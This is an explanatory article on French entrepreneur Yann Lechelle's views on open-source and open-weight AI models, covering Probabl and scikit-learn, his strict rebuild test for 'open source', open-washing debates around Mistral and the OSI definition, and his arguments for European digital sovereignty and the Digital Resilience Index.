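# Yann Lechelle's views on open-source and open-weight AI models

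## Who Yann Lechelle is and what an AI model consists of

Yann Lechelle is a French technology entrepreneur and a co-founder of Probabl, the Paris company that maintains scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library. He argues that Europe should build on open technology, in AI and elsewhere, so that it depends less on a few closed, mostly American suppliers. In ordinary software, "open source" means that anyone may use, study, change and share the source code. Lechelle wants the term to stay as strict for AI, so that a system is called open source only if outsiders can rebuild it from its code and data.

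### Career

Lechelle worked in voice recognition and cloud computing before he took up open source machine learning as a business. According to pretalx's *Yann Lechelle*, a speaker biography from September 2025, he led the start-up Snips from its seed stage to its sale to Sonos, the American maker of smart speakers. Snips made voice-processing software that ran on the user's own device, while many rivals sent recordings to a remote server. He then ran Scaleway, a French cloud provider that competes with Amazon, Microsoft and Google in renting out computing power and storage. The only dates on record for that job, March 2020 to May 2023, come from an investor database, Zonebourse's *Historique de carrière de Yann Lechelle*. PyCon DE's *Yann Lechelle*, a conference biography from 2026, credits him with tripling Scaleway's staff to 600.

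His present title is a little unclear. He was still Probabl's chief executive in October 2025, when The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week* profiled the company. The 2026 PyCon DE biography lists him as "co-founder, Executive President and Chairman", and *From Digital Sovereignty to Digital Resilience* (Djaiz, Lechelle and Pons, 2026), a set of slides from a December 2025 conference, gives him nearly the same title. But Caisse des Dépôts' *Cycle de recherches transversal* (2026), the minutes of a seminar on 19 February 2026, lists him as Probabl's "PDG", the French title for a combined chairman and chief executive. He may have handed over the daily running of the company, or only changed his title. None of these sources names a successor.

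### How Probabl came about and who pays for it

Scikit-learn started as a side project and was developed at Inria, France's national research institute for digital science. Gaël Varoquaux, an Inria researcher and one of the library's leading developers, explained in June 2024 that it was hard to fund because people make fortunes in software by locking customers in or selling access to data, and a good open source library is designed to make both impossible. In 2022 the French government asked Inria to develop a suite of open tools for data science and, by Varoquaux's account, promised "dozens of millions of Euros" on condition that the researchers produce a plan for sustaining the work and find private investors to back it. Varoquaux wrote that "this is not what I'm good at", so the researchers turned to Lechelle.

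Lechelle gave much the same account in a late 2024 interview on the Practical AI podcast, *scikit-learn & data science you own*. He recalled that the state wanted the project to break even one day, and that the team replied that a research centre doesn't do that. He added that he trained as a software engineer and is not a data scientist.

Probabl says it launched at the end of 2023. The Innovator's *Can Europe Compete On AI?* (about June 2024) says the company started on 1 February 2024 with a team of 14, ten of them from Inria. The first date is probably when the company was announced and the second when work began, since Varoquaux also says that Inria's scikit-learn developers moved to Probabl in February.

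Probabl's funding is both public and private. France 2030, the government's investment plan, set aside €32 million for open source tools. The Innovator reported in 2024 that part of it was going to Probabl, but did not give the amount. French Tech Journal's *Can Probabl.ai Catalyze Open-Source Innovation in Machine Learning?* reports that investors including Mozilla Ventures and Apertu Capital put in €5.5 million that year. Probabl raised another €13 million in October 2025, bringing the total to €18.5 million. Sifted's *Open-source startup powering Spotify and JP Morgan's AI raises €13m seed* (2025) reports that the French venture firm Serena and the hedge fund Capital Fund Management led that round. French Tech Souveraineté, a state fund, also took part. Lechelle told Sifted that having the state and Inria as shareholders had put off many venture capitalists, who "thought it would be too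 complicated politically".

Lechelle says that before he incorporated Probabl, he designed safeguards to stop it from closing the software once investors want their return. French law lets a company write a mission into its bylaws, and Probabl's is to create open source software for data science. Outside investors hold one bloc of votes, founders and employees a second, and public institutions a third. Inria kept ownership of the scikit-learn brand, and Lechelle told Practical AI that Probabl can lose the use of the brand if it abandons the mission. "We won't change the licence," he told Sifted in October 2025.

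These constraints are real but limited. The mission obliges Probabl to produce open source software, but not to open everything it sells. In 2024 Lechelle said of the product then in development that "some of it will be open source". The best protection for scikit-learn's users is the library's licence, which predates Probabl and lets anyone copy the code and continue developing it without the company. About half of the core developers also work elsewhere.

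Lechelle has a commercial interest in his position because Probabl sells services and products built around open source software and does better when companies and governments prefer such software. He has also served as an expert on France 2030 investment committees, according to OpenForum Europe's 2025 biography, *Yann Lechelle*, which does not connect that role with France 2030's support for Probabl.

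### Where his views are on record

Lechelle has explained his views mostly in interviews and talks. His most precise statement about AI models is a LinkedIn post on what "open source" should mean, which The Innovator quoted in 2024. The Practical AI interview is much longer and entirely in his own words, but most of it is about scikit-learn and Probabl, his company. At a Paris conference in 2024, he said that "AI should be a white box, not a black box", according to French Tech Journal. His 2025 interviews are about Probabl's business.

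The main source for 2026 is the seminar minutes that Caisse des Dépôts, a French public investment group, published in March. They summarise what Lechelle said, so the wording is largely the note-taker's, apart from a few quoted phrases, such as open source as the "arme du challenger" (the challenger's weapon). The minutes link that doctrine to a book, *Ouvertarisme*, a word coined from the French for "open", and PyCon DE lists him as the author of a site, ouvertarisme.fr. His newest project is the Digital Resilience Index, a tool for measuring how far an organisation depends on outside technology. *À l'heure de l'action en faveur d'une souveraineté numérique française et européenne* (2026), Caisse des Dépôts' press release for the launch, lists him as one of the index's three co-founders.

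Two things limit what one can conclude from all this. His statements about AI models date largely from 2024, and the field has changed a great deal since. He also talks far more about software libraries, clouds and suppliers than about models that anyone can download. His arguments for scikit-learn do not automatically apply to a large language model, which is a different kind of thing.

### What scikit-learn does

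Scikit-learn is used mostly on data arranged in tables. Suppose a bank has a table of past card payments, one per row, with columns for the amount, whether the payment was made at night and whether it came from a country new to the customer. The last column records whether the payment was fraudulent. An analyst picks a method from the library and calls the "fit" function, which searches for the numbers that best link the other columns to the last one. A second function, "predict", applies those numbers to payments whose outcome nobody knows yet.

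With one of the simplest methods, logistic regression, the result might look like this (the figures are invented):

z = −6 + 0.002 × (amount in euros) + 1.5 × (1 if at night) + 2 × (1 if new country)

probability of fraud = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A €900 payment at night from a new country gives z = −0.7 and a probability of about 33%. For a €40 lunch at home, z is −5.92 and the probability is about 0.3%. The bank might block the €900 payment until the customer confirms it, and approve the €40 payment.

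The four numbers in the formula for z are the model's weights, the values it has learned from the data. Anyone at the bank can read them and see why the system flagged a payment. This is much of what Lechelle means by a white box. He told Practical AI that companies are entering "an age of liability" for AI and need to find out why a model gave a particular result. That is hard with deep learning, the family of methods behind today's language models. His contrast with deep learning is fair for a formula like this one but less fair for the library as a whole, which also offers methods that combine hundreds of decision trees and that nobody can understand at a glance.

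A large language model (LLM) is also a set of learned numbers, but it has billions of weights and learns them from enormous amounts of text, usually by predicting the next fragment of a passage. The bank's analyst can fit the fraud model on an ordinary processor, whereas training an LLM from scratch takes specialised chips and a great deal of money, so a few developers do it and everyone else uses the result.

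Lechelle told The Innovator in October 2025 that tables are something LLMs "don't deal with, or in a way that is massively inefficient". This was a simplified sales pitch. He had been more careful the year before, when he told Practical AI that scikit-learn did better on certain kinds of problem, but that more data and better techniques might one day make it obsolete. His host, Daniel Whitenack, instead expected language models to use scikit-learn as a tool, which would make it more valuable.

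There is no doubt that the library is popular, though the figures for it don't agree very well:

- About June 2024: 1.5 billion downloads in total and 65 million a month, of which 25% went to China, 22% to the United States and 3% to France (The Innovator, from the statistics site Pypistats).
- Later in 2024: "over 45 million" a month in French Tech Journal, 80 million a month according to Lechelle on Practical AI.
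- October 2025: 2.5 billion in total (Sifted).
- Undated: more than 100 million a month, in Probabl's entry on an event page of the consultancy Artefact.

If both totals are right, scikit-learn averaged a little over 60 million downloads a month between mid-2024 and October 2025. These figures don't count people, because automated systems download the library again whenever they build or test a program. Lechelle says nearly 900,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub depend on scikit-learn, which is a better sign of how much other software relies on it.

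Scikit-learn doesn't include a trained model, and this is what matters most about it for the argument about openness. The library is only code, so users supply their own data, train their own weights, and may keep both secret. A bank can build its fraud detector entirely with open source tools without telling customers anything about how it works, even when it blocks their payments. There is also no question about whether scikit-learn is "really" open source, because the code is all there is to release.

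### The parts of an AI model

With an LLM there is much more to release, and the developer can decide about each part separately.

| Part | What it is | What a user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The programs that prepare the data and adjust the weights | Check the method, or run it on other data |
| Training data | The text and other material the model learned from | Look for errors, bias or private information; with the code, train the model again |
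| Weights | The learned numbers that determine the output | Run the model on one's own machines and adapt it with further training |
| Licence | The legal terms attached to the other parts | Use, change or resell them as far as the terms allow |

A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private. Customers can't run the model themselves, so they send their requests to servers run by the developer or a partner. If the developer raises the price or withdraws the model, they have to accept the change or leave. When a developer publishes the weights, along with enough code to run them, the model is open-weight. A hospital could install an open-weight model on its own computers, keep patient records in the building and use the same version for years.

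The same company can release some models openly and keep others closed. Mistral, the best-known French developer of language models, made its name with models it released openly. In 2024 it launched Mistral Large, which customers could use only through a paid service, and The Innovator reported that this disappointed some of Mistral's supporters.

Someone who receives an ordinary program without its source code can run it but will have a hard time changing it. A model released as weights without its training data is easier to change, because further training on new examples can alter its behaviour quite a lot at modest cost. But the user can't check what the original data contained, or remove something from it and retrain the model. Publishing the weights also doesn't make the model a white box like the fraud formula, because hardly anybody can say what a given one of its billions of numbers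 does.

Any programmer with a laptop can use their right to rebuild scikit-learn. Training a large language model takes far more chips and money, so even when all its code and data are released, only companies, states and well-funded laboratories can rebuild it. Everyone else can read the code, search the data and check the developer's claims against both.

The licence can matter as much as any of the files. Scikit-learn's licence is very permissive, and Lechelle told The Innovator in 2024 that "you can do anything you want with the library". Some developers of open-weight models set narrower terms, such as a ban on certain uses or a special condition for very large companies. A model can therefore be free to download but restricted in how people may use it, and developers have also called such models "open source".

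## What Lechelle counts as open-source AI

Lechelle objected to this loose use of the term in a 2024 LinkedIn post, which The Innovator quoted around June of that year. "Open source should normally be a strict definition," he wrote. He said the developer should provide every item, so that other people can "recompile/rebuild the output" from the source, by which he meant "code and data". He complained that "open sourcing" had become a verb for "putting something out there in the open to let people play with". He added that some developers had called their LLMs open source without paying much attention to what the term means.

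The passage is only a few sentences long, and "normally" allows for exceptions, but it is precise enough to apply to real models.

### The rebuild test

In ordinary software, a programmer writes source code and a compiler turns it into a program that a computer can run. Anyone who has the source can repeat that step. Lechelle applies the same idea to AI: the weights correspond to the compiled program, and the training code and training data together correspond to the source. To test a language model this way, an outsider would have to:

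1. collect everything the developer has published and check that the licence allows its use
2. run the developer's code for cleaning and filtering the data, to get the text the model learned from
3. run the training code on that text with the developer's settings, which produces a new set of weights
4. compare the new model with the original.

If the outsider can't reproduce the model because the developer has withheld something, the model isn't open source. Releasing the weights doesn't change this, because they are the output of training. Read literally, the test would let a developer pass by publishing the code and data without the weights, although "every item" suggests that Lechelle would want the weights too.

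The comparison at the end is harder for AI than for software. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, explains why in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. It says programmers can reliably rebuild the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, from its source code, but even the creators of a modern AI system find it hard to repeat the training reliably. Lechelle doesn't say in his post how close the rebuilt model has to be. If he meant identical weights, hardly any large model could pass, so it is more sensible to take him to mean a model that performs about as well and behaves similarly.

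### Four releases

| Release | What the public gets | Terms | Can outsiders rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | All the code (there is no trained model) | Very permissive licence | Yes |
| Mistral Large, as sold in 2024 | Answers from a paid service | Payment for access, with no right to the code | No |
| Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | Weights and some code to run them | Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, for the weights | No, the training data is missing |
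| OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI | Weights, training code and the dataset, Dolma | Open terms for the model; Dolma's licence was restrictive at first and later permissive | Yes, with enough computing power |

People are most likely to disagree about whether Mistral Large 3 counts as open source. In March 2025, *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Mistral was returning to open releases to compete with the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Mistral 3 family followed in December, and according to eWEEK's *Mistral 3 Launches for Open AI Era* (2025), every model in it has an Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may run, change or resell the models, so the licence doesn't stop Mistral Large 3 from counting as open source.

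The obstacle is the data. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3*, an entry in a database that rates models on 14 features, lists no information about the data behind the base model and only minimal code for running it. The entry is a bit careless, since several of its links lead to pages about the much older Mistral 7B and the release date it gives, February 2025, is ten months too early. But Andreas Liesenfeld, a researcher who writes for the index, also wrote on the day of the release that Mistral had published the weights and kept the training data "under wraps". Liesenfeld (2025) called this open-washing because, in his view, Mistral was passing off an open-weight model as open source.

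Liesenfeld also wrote that "Europe does not need more open-weight models". This is hard to reconcile with his concession that Mistral Large 3 fills a gap for high-performance European models and helps organisations keep control of their data. He is more convincing when he says that nobody can properly evaluate a model, or check that it complies with the law, without knowing what it learned from. He recommended Apertus, a Swiss family of models, for its openness and access to data. France also has Lucie 7B, which Hunter (2025) presented as a French-focused model released with its data, its code and both its final and intermediate weights. Lucie has 7 billion weights, about a hundredth as many as Mistral Large 3's 675 billion. Developers can meet Lechelle's standard, but the European examples are much smaller than Mistral's flagship.

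### Open-washing

A developer that withholds part of a model is open-washing only if it also claims that the model is open. Mistral Large was a closed product in 2024, and selling a closed product as closed is honest.

This was already common when Lechelle wrote his post. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, examined 40 language models and 6 image generators and concluded that many supposedly open source models were "'open weight' at best". They wrote that companies typically announce an "open" model in a blog post, add a table of flattering test scores, and never publish the documentation a scientific paper would need. The companies benefit from open source's goodwill while avoiding scrutiny of their data. They argued that this also makes it harder for smaller, more open projects to find funding.

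Developers also have a legal motive. The drafts of the EU's AI Act that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse studied excused openly licensed models from some documentation duties. According to *In-depth analysis open source practices in artificial intelligence* (2024), a report by the French data protection regulator CNIL, the adopted Act describes a type of licence that lets people freely use, modify and redistribute a model, but doesn't define open source AI. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had warned that a developer could benefit by putting such a licence on the weights, the least readable part of the system.

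Much of the confusion is probably unintentional. Gabriel Toscano, a master's student at Duke University, collected data on about 20,000 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* reports that nearly 60% of the models labelled "open" had no licence, so users couldn't tell what they were allowed to do with them. His keyword search also picked up some irrelevant models, so the percentage is rough. Politicians use the term loosely too. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42*, the minutes of a French parliamentary hearing in the 2025–26 session, records the chair telling Mistral that "votre modèle est open source" (your model is open source).

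A search found no stated view from Lechelle on how open Mistral's models are. The remark in The Innovator about disappointed supporters was the journalist's. Mistral Large 3 fails the test in Lechelle's post, but this is an inference, and he is not known to have said it.

His company and Mistral both signed the Open Source Initiative's *Open letter* (2025), urging the French, German and EU leaders that November to back open source AI. The letter describes open source as technology that is "free to use, inspect, adapt, and share", and doesn't mention rebuilding. Liesenfeld accused Mistral of ignoring principles it had just endorsed. That accusation goes too far, because the signatories asked governments to make public data available to developers but didn't commit to publishing their own data.

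### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024, some months after Lechelle's post. The initiative's director, Stefano Maffulli, called the definition "a starting point" and admitted to "the occasional heated exchange" during its development (BigDATAwire, 2024).

Under the Open Source Initiative's text, the developer of an open source AI system must release the complete code for training and running it, the parameters (which include the weights) and "data information". The last of these means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". It must include:

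- a complete description of all the data, including any that the developer can't share: where it came from, how the developer selected it, and how they labelled and filtered it
- a list of all the publicly available data and where to find it
- a list of all the data that third parties can supply, including for a fee, and where to get it.

The definition doesn't require the developer to share the dataset, even when sharing it is legal. The initiative goes further in its FAQ, where it lists "all legally shareable data" among the things needed to modify a system and says that openly licensed data "must be shared". OSPO Alliance (2025) likewise told its audience in January 2025 that the definition covers the actual dataset "when allowed".

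Lechelle's test and the initiative's have much the same purpose. The Open Source Initiative wrote in *Explaining the concept of Data information*, a 2024 post about an earlier draft of its definition, that people should have what they need "to recreate that AI system from scratch". The two tests give different results when the data is well described but unavailable. Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, is an example. Volunteers who tried out the initiative's definition found that Pythia met it, but Pythia's training dataset, the Pile, went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. Pythia was open source by Lechelle's test while people could get the Pile, and arguably stopped being open source when they couldn't, although the model hadn't changed.

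Mistral's models do badly on both tests. The volunteers rejected Mixtral, one of its earlier open-weight models, and the 2024 post said that Mistral's models would fail even with a suitable licence, because the company didn't share data information. The same reasoning rules out Mistral Large 3. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) identified the definition's main value as its clarity about what open source AI is not, even though the rules on sharing data remain contentious.

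### Data that nobody may share

The initiative didn't require the data because developers often can't lawfully publish it. A law may let a company train on copyrighted text or medical records but forbid it to pass them on. The rules also vary by country. In 2024 the initiative thought the Pile was probably legal to share in Japan but wasn't sure about the EU. It asked whether a model trained on the Pile would then be open source only in Japan. Some training methods never produce a dataset. In federated learning, for instance, the data stays on many separate machines that each contribute to the training.

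Developers also have an incentive to keep their training data private, because publishing it makes them easier to sue. The initiative suspected that closed developers had trained on the same disputed material as open ones, but this is much harder to prove when nobody outside the company can see the data. The initiative therefore feared that a strict rule would confine open source AI to a "tiny" niche of models trained only on open data.

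These are good reasons to withhold data, but weaker reasons to call the result open source. A hospital could publish a diagnostic model's weights and code, describe the patient records in detail, and call the model open-weight. The initiative replies that another hospital could use the description to build a similar dataset from its own patients. That would be useful, but it would produce a different model and wouldn't reveal mistakes in the original records. In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) argue more generally that code and weights without documentation and training data don't give people the freedoms that open source is supposed to guarantee.

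The label still matters to the hospital if the law or public buyers favour AI that counts as open source. A strict definition would then penalise developers for protecting patients' privacy. Lechelle's word "normally" might allow an exception here, but he doesn't mention one in his post.

The other objection is that most users can't afford to retrain a large model, so a right to rebuild it may seem worthless to them. But Lechelle's test requires the developer to withhold nothing, whether or not a given user can afford the chips. Most people who use open source software never compile it themselves, but they benefit because others can. This reply is weaker for very large models than for ordinary software, because so few organisations could retrain them. It is stronger for a model the size of Lucie.

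### Degrees of openness

In his post, Lechelle also welcomed a different approach. In February 2024, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers and practitioners for the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI. Lechelle wrote that "a nuanced framework will help structure the conversation" and help avoid "open source washing".

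The framework appears in Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*. It divides a model into data, code and weights, and also covers the computing infrastructure underneath and the product on top. A developer can release each part more or less openly, and each can have its own licence, documentation and safeguards. The framework deliberately includes no list of requirements. Basdevant and colleagues ask whether the dataset should count as a model's source code but don't answer. Lechelle treats it as source in his post, whereas the Open Source Initiative says training data "does not equate to a software source code".

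Lechelle can want a strict definition and still praise a framework that doesn't set one, just as an exam can have both marks out of 100 and a pass mark. Under the framework, Mistral Large 3 is very open in its weights and closed in its data, and it doesn't meet Lechelle's definition. The Open Source Initiative's *Exploring openness in AI* similarly welcomes the convening's work and notes that the goal "was not to define Open Source AI". A post on the initiative's forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, acknowledges several efforts to measure degrees of openness but insists that the definition "must be binary".

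Lechelle's view conflicts with the idea that "open source" itself should be a matter of degree. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the software company Percona, told ITPro in *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say* that the initiative should have helped define a "spectrum" instead of using a "one size fits all" approach. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse similarly argue that sorting models into open and closed loses too much information. They have a point, because the Mistral Large of 2024 and Mistral Large 3 both fail Lechelle's test, yet a customer can do far more with the one they can download. But if every partial release counts as somewhat open source, developers can go on using the term much as they did when Lechelle complained about it. It would be better to keep "open source" for models that pass and describe the rest by what their developers released, as "open-weight" already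 does.

A framework that sets no threshold for calling a model open source probably won't stop open-washing by itself. Its co-authors included Maffulli, whose initiative was writing a strict definition, and Yann LeCun of Meta. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had singled out Meta for insistently claiming that its Llama models were open source. Maffulli and LeCun could both sign the framework because it didn't settle which side was right about what counts as open source.

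The framework still doesn't decide this in its 2026 version, published in *Communications of the ACM*. According to Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI*, it treats openness as a gradient and deliberately avoids prescribing one "correct" level for every system. It also holds that judging a model's safety requires looking at its safeguards and the setting in which people use it, not only its weights. Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* presents the article as a contribution to that summer's American debate over whether to restrict open models. In July, dozens of technology companies had signed a letter against premature restrictions, titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The title uses "open weights", the more exact term, and Lechelle had asked for that kind of precision two years earlier.

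## How open technology is meant to reduce Europe's dependence

If a developer withholds part of a system, its customers have to keep going back to that developer for it. Lechelle's argument about Europe concerns this kind of dependence, and it covers chips and clouds as well as AI models. He gave The Innovator a short version in 2024. The longest version is his sworn testimony of 26 March 2026 to a French parliamentary inquiry, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2026). Put together, the argument has four steps:

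1. American companies dominate chips, cloud computing and software.
2. Whoever doesn't control the infrastructure they rely on has no sovereignty.
3. Users can run open technology on any machine and keep it if a supplier leaves or raises its prices.
4. European governments and companies should therefore adopt it, and buy it from European suppliers.

### How dependent Europe is

Lechelle is clearly right that American companies dominate cloud computing. According to the slides by Djaiz and colleagues, non-European providers control 70% of the European market. At the hearing, Lechelle cited a study by Asterès, a French economics consultancy, which found that €260 billion a year leaves Europe for foreign suppliers. He said a third of it pays for cloud services and a quarter for software rented over the internet, or roughly €150 billion in total. But in the slides, those two items account for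 almost the whole €260 billion. Even the lower figure is about 150 times the annual revenue he gave for OVH, one of Europe's largest cloud companies.

Lechelle's claim that dependence rules out sovereignty is more doubtful. "If you don't control your technological infrastructure, you have no sovereignty," he said in 2024. By that standard hardly any country is sovereign, since even American chip designers rely on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands.

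Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the same inquiry on 12 May 2026 that Europe "évidemment" (obviously) couldn't compete in AI without depending on foreign suppliers, according to the Assemblée nationale minutes. He treated sovereignty as bargaining power, which Europe gains by making and exporting some digital services. Lechelle took a similar position in 2026, saying he didn't want to exclude American products and proposing to replace them layer by layer.

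In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted the distribution of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so Europeans can't assume they will always be able to rent the best American systems.

### What an open licence can't replace

Suppose a French insurer answers customers' questions with an open-weight model that runs on an American cloud. The developer can't withdraw the model, as it could a closed one, but the cloud provider can still close the insurer's account. The insurer could then move the weights, its data and its other software to a new host, but that would take a lot of work. If it ran the model on a European cloud or its own servers, neither the developer nor an American cloud provider could cut it off.

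The chips would still be American, and Lechelle conceded at the hearing that Europe needs ten to twenty years to catch up in making them. But he pointed out that customers own the chips they buy, whereas they rent nearly every layer of technology above them. Ownership protects the insurer, whose existing servers would keep working if exports stopped, but it offers less protection to a company that has to keep expanding. Mensch put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $50 billion over five years, and an AI developer that couldn't get new chips would soon fall behind.

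A bigger problem with relying on openness is that an open licence lets a European company offer the same software as Amazon but doesn't supply the capital or the customers. Some of Lechelle's own evidence points to this. He told the inquiry that Europeans contribute more to open source than Americans do, and gave Linux and the World Wide Web as examples of European work. Mensch said that running a cloud largely comes down to knowing how to use open source software, which has become the world's infrastructure. Europe therefore became dependent on American clouds while open source was spreading, and those clouds run partly on software that Europeans wrote.

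Open source also doesn't stop a cloud provider from locking customers in. Lechelle described how large providers attract start-ups with prices that can even be negative, then charge them exorbitant amounts to leave. Providers can do this even when every program the customer runs is open source, so his claim at the hearing that whatever is open is interoperable is too strong. Souveraine Tech, a French publication on digital sovereignty, argues that open and closed products should both be judged by whether a customer can actually leave, with documented formats and a contractual deadline for exporting data.

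Lechelle doesn't rely on open licences alone to reduce Europe's dependence. He belongs to EuroStack, a group of European technology suppliers that wants to redirect spending to European suppliers. According to HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers, EuroStack wants services to be built mostly on open source software, and also requires the supplier's ultimate parent company to have its headquarters in Europe and be free of decisive foreign control. A European subsidiary of an American cloud company would therefore not qualify, even if all its software were open source.

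### Ouvertarisme

Lechelle calls his doctrine "ouvertarisme", which PyCon DE summarises as "adopt open technology to reduce dependencies, measure resilience to govern it". He told the inquiry that challengers everywhere use openness as a tactic to catch up. He said open source had been an explicit part of China's strategy since 2022, and that Lithuania had used it to digitise its economy.

The doctrine covers more than software. Lechelle described a "gradient" that runs through open science, open data, open source, open weights for AI, open standards, open hardware and open platforms. He sees each as a way to make products work together and weaken lock-in. He listed open weights separately from open source, which fits his strict 2024 definition, under which open weights don't count as open source even though they can reduce dependence.

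If openness is a tactic for catching up, a company has less reason to keep its technology open once it is ahead. Any challenger can also use the tactic. A Chinese developer trying to overtake OpenAI has the same reason to publish its weights as a French one, and European developers then have to compete with free Chinese models.

### How Probabl applies the argument

According to Probabl's manifesto, as The Innovator reported it in 2024, everyone from individual researchers to nation states should have access to the same data science tools. Users should be able to run these tools on their own machines or on any cloud, without being locked in to any provider. The manifesto also presents open source as a way to strengthen "data and operational sovereignty at all levels".

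The company planned to make money from training, support, certification, hosting and managed services built around a free library. Its inspiration is Red Hat, an American company that sold supported versions of Linux to businesses. Businesses could use Linux for free, but many preferred to pay someone to test it, fix security holes and help when something broke. IBM bought Red Hat in 2019 for $34 billion.

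Lechelle said Probabl's approach is "reversible", meaning a data scientist with "more time than money" can go back to the free version. Suppose the bank with the fraud detector pays Probabl to host and support it, then cancels. The bank still has scikit-learn, its data and its model weights, so it can run the detector on its own server. But it has to handle updates and monitoring itself, and replace any paid features that Probabl built on top of the library and hasn't made open source.

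### Getting Europeans to buy

Lechelle told the inquiry that European alternatives exist and that investment will follow once the orders come in, so he doesn't think Europe needs to spend more on developing them. He said that redirecting 1% to 3% of the money that leaves Europe would immediately double or triple local suppliers' revenue. Two percent of €260 billion is €5.2 billion, or five times OVH's revenue, so a small shift would matter a great deal to companies of that size.

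But he also said that European suppliers are too small and don't match what buyers expect. American companies sell an integrated bundle, while a European buyer has to assemble the pieces from several suppliers.

Lechelle's remedies concentrate on public purchasing. He wants a European equivalent of the American Small Business Act, which steers some government contracts to small companies. He also suggested that public buyers could require software built on open source, partly to get around European rules that favour the lowest bid. This would make it easier to change supplier, but it wouldn't necessarily help European companies, since Red Hat, an American company, could meet the requirement.

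The European Commission has accepted part of the diagnosis. Solutions Magazine's *For the first time, open-source software is seen as a lever* reports that, in its 2026 open source strategy, the Commission names Mistral among Europe's leading open source companies and acknowledges that such companies struggle to win public contracts. In December the SuperStack coalition set out to help European open source grow. In *L'open source européen s'unit au sein de la coalition SuperStack*, Brès (2026) questioned how much the coalition could achieve with the Commission's resources and no commercial guarantee.

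### The Digital Resilience Index

Lechelle wants to persuade private buyers by showing them how dependent they are. The Digital Resilience Index, or IRN from its French name, launched at the French economy ministry on 26 January 2026. According to Caisse des Dépôts, Lechelle founded it with David Djaïz of the consultancy Ascend Partners and Arno Pons of the think tank Digital New Deal. A non-profit association runs the index, with the head of Caisse des Dépôts as honorary president.

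The December 2025 slides divide the index into eight pillars:

- governance, including who owns and finances the supplier
- law, including exposure to foreign legislation
- control of data and AI
- the ability to operate and migrate systems independently
- the supply chain, including the origin of hardware and its built-in code
- interoperability and transparency, including open licences
- security and compliance
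- environmental sustainability.

An organisation first identifies its critical activities and the applications that support them. It ranks those applications by importance, works out what each depends on and has its management confirm the result. It can then assess one or more critical systems itself. At the launch, the founders planned to accredit consultancies to carry out assessments and award a label.

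The slides include sample results for a company with five applications. Higher scores mean greater resilience.

| Application | Importance | Autonomy | Maturity | Compliance | Cybersecurity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance system | Critical | 48 | 65 | 72 | 58 | 59 |
| Customer records | High | 62 | 71 | 80 | 75 | 71 |
| Human resources and payroll | Medium | 76 | 68 | 82 | 67 | 73 |
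| Customer portal | Critical | 43 | 52 | 61 | 58 | 52 |
| Business analytics | Medium | 82 | 77 | 85 | 78 | 80 |

The company's overall score is the simple average of the last column:

(59 + 71 + 73 + 52 + 80) / 5 = 67

The slides don't give the formula for each application's score. It isn't a plain average of the four columns, which would give the finance system 61.

The overall average has a more serious flaw, because it leaves out the "importance" column. The two critical applications score only 59 and 52. If critical applications counted three times and the "high" one twice, the company would score 63. If the company moved its customer portal to software it controls and raised that score from 52 to 72, its unweighted average would rise four points, to 71. Raising business analytics from 80 to 100 would add the same four points but leave the portal as fragile as before. Managers should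 look at the individual scores, which are probably the most useful part of the index anyway.

The AI criteria in the slides are whether an organisation can trace how people use its models, whether its AI pipelines are under EU control and whether it can develop new technology itself. The launch announcement also lists the "explainability" of AI models among the technological dependencies to measure. The description of the AI pillar doesn't mention open weights or training data. Access to source code and open licences count elsewhere, but many of the criteria concern whether the people, companies and laws involved are European, so a closed European model might do rather well.

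Caisse des Dépôts calls the index an "open standard", but it is not open source by Lechelle's definition because its licence forbids commercial use and the sharing of modified versions. Scores would be hard to compare if everyone edited the criteria, which is a sensible reason to forbid sharing modified versions. The founders also have an interest in the results, since Ascend Partners offers assessments and Probabl sells open source software.

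### Mistral

At the March hearing, Lechelle said Mistral was growing fast and that one could hope it would become a "consolidator", a company big enough to buy up others. He did not comment on its models. A search found no other remarks from him on Mistral, and none on any other European model builder. In his 2024 LinkedIn post he had written, "Let's avoid concentration of knowledge by just a handful of companies." A European consolidator would also concentrate knowledge, though under European control.

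Mensch said in May 2026 that Mistral had 1,000 employees and a valuation of €12 billion. It was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year and spending the same amount on research and development. About 75% of its revenue came from Europe. *Mistral* (Ostrovsky, 2026) described openness as the company's business strategy at a time when many leading AI companies had retreated from it. Mensch called open models a technique for displacing established companies, and Lechelle explains ouvertarisme in much the same way.

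Mistral earns money by running models for customers or by installing its platform on their machines for a licence fee. Mensch said one model was priced at €1 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to it and €3 per million it produces. He estimated the gross margin on such services at about 50%, which helps pay for training new models.

Mensch and Lechelle disagree about where Europe should start. Lechelle told the inquiry that rented servers are a commodity that French companies often sell for less than American companies do, so buyers could switch now. Mensch replied in effect that this market is a poor place to build a large company because its margins are too low. He would start with AI, where margins are higher, and use the profits to build the cheaper services underneath it. Lechelle's route is easier for customers, but Mensch explains more convincingly how a European supplier could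 grow large enough to compete.

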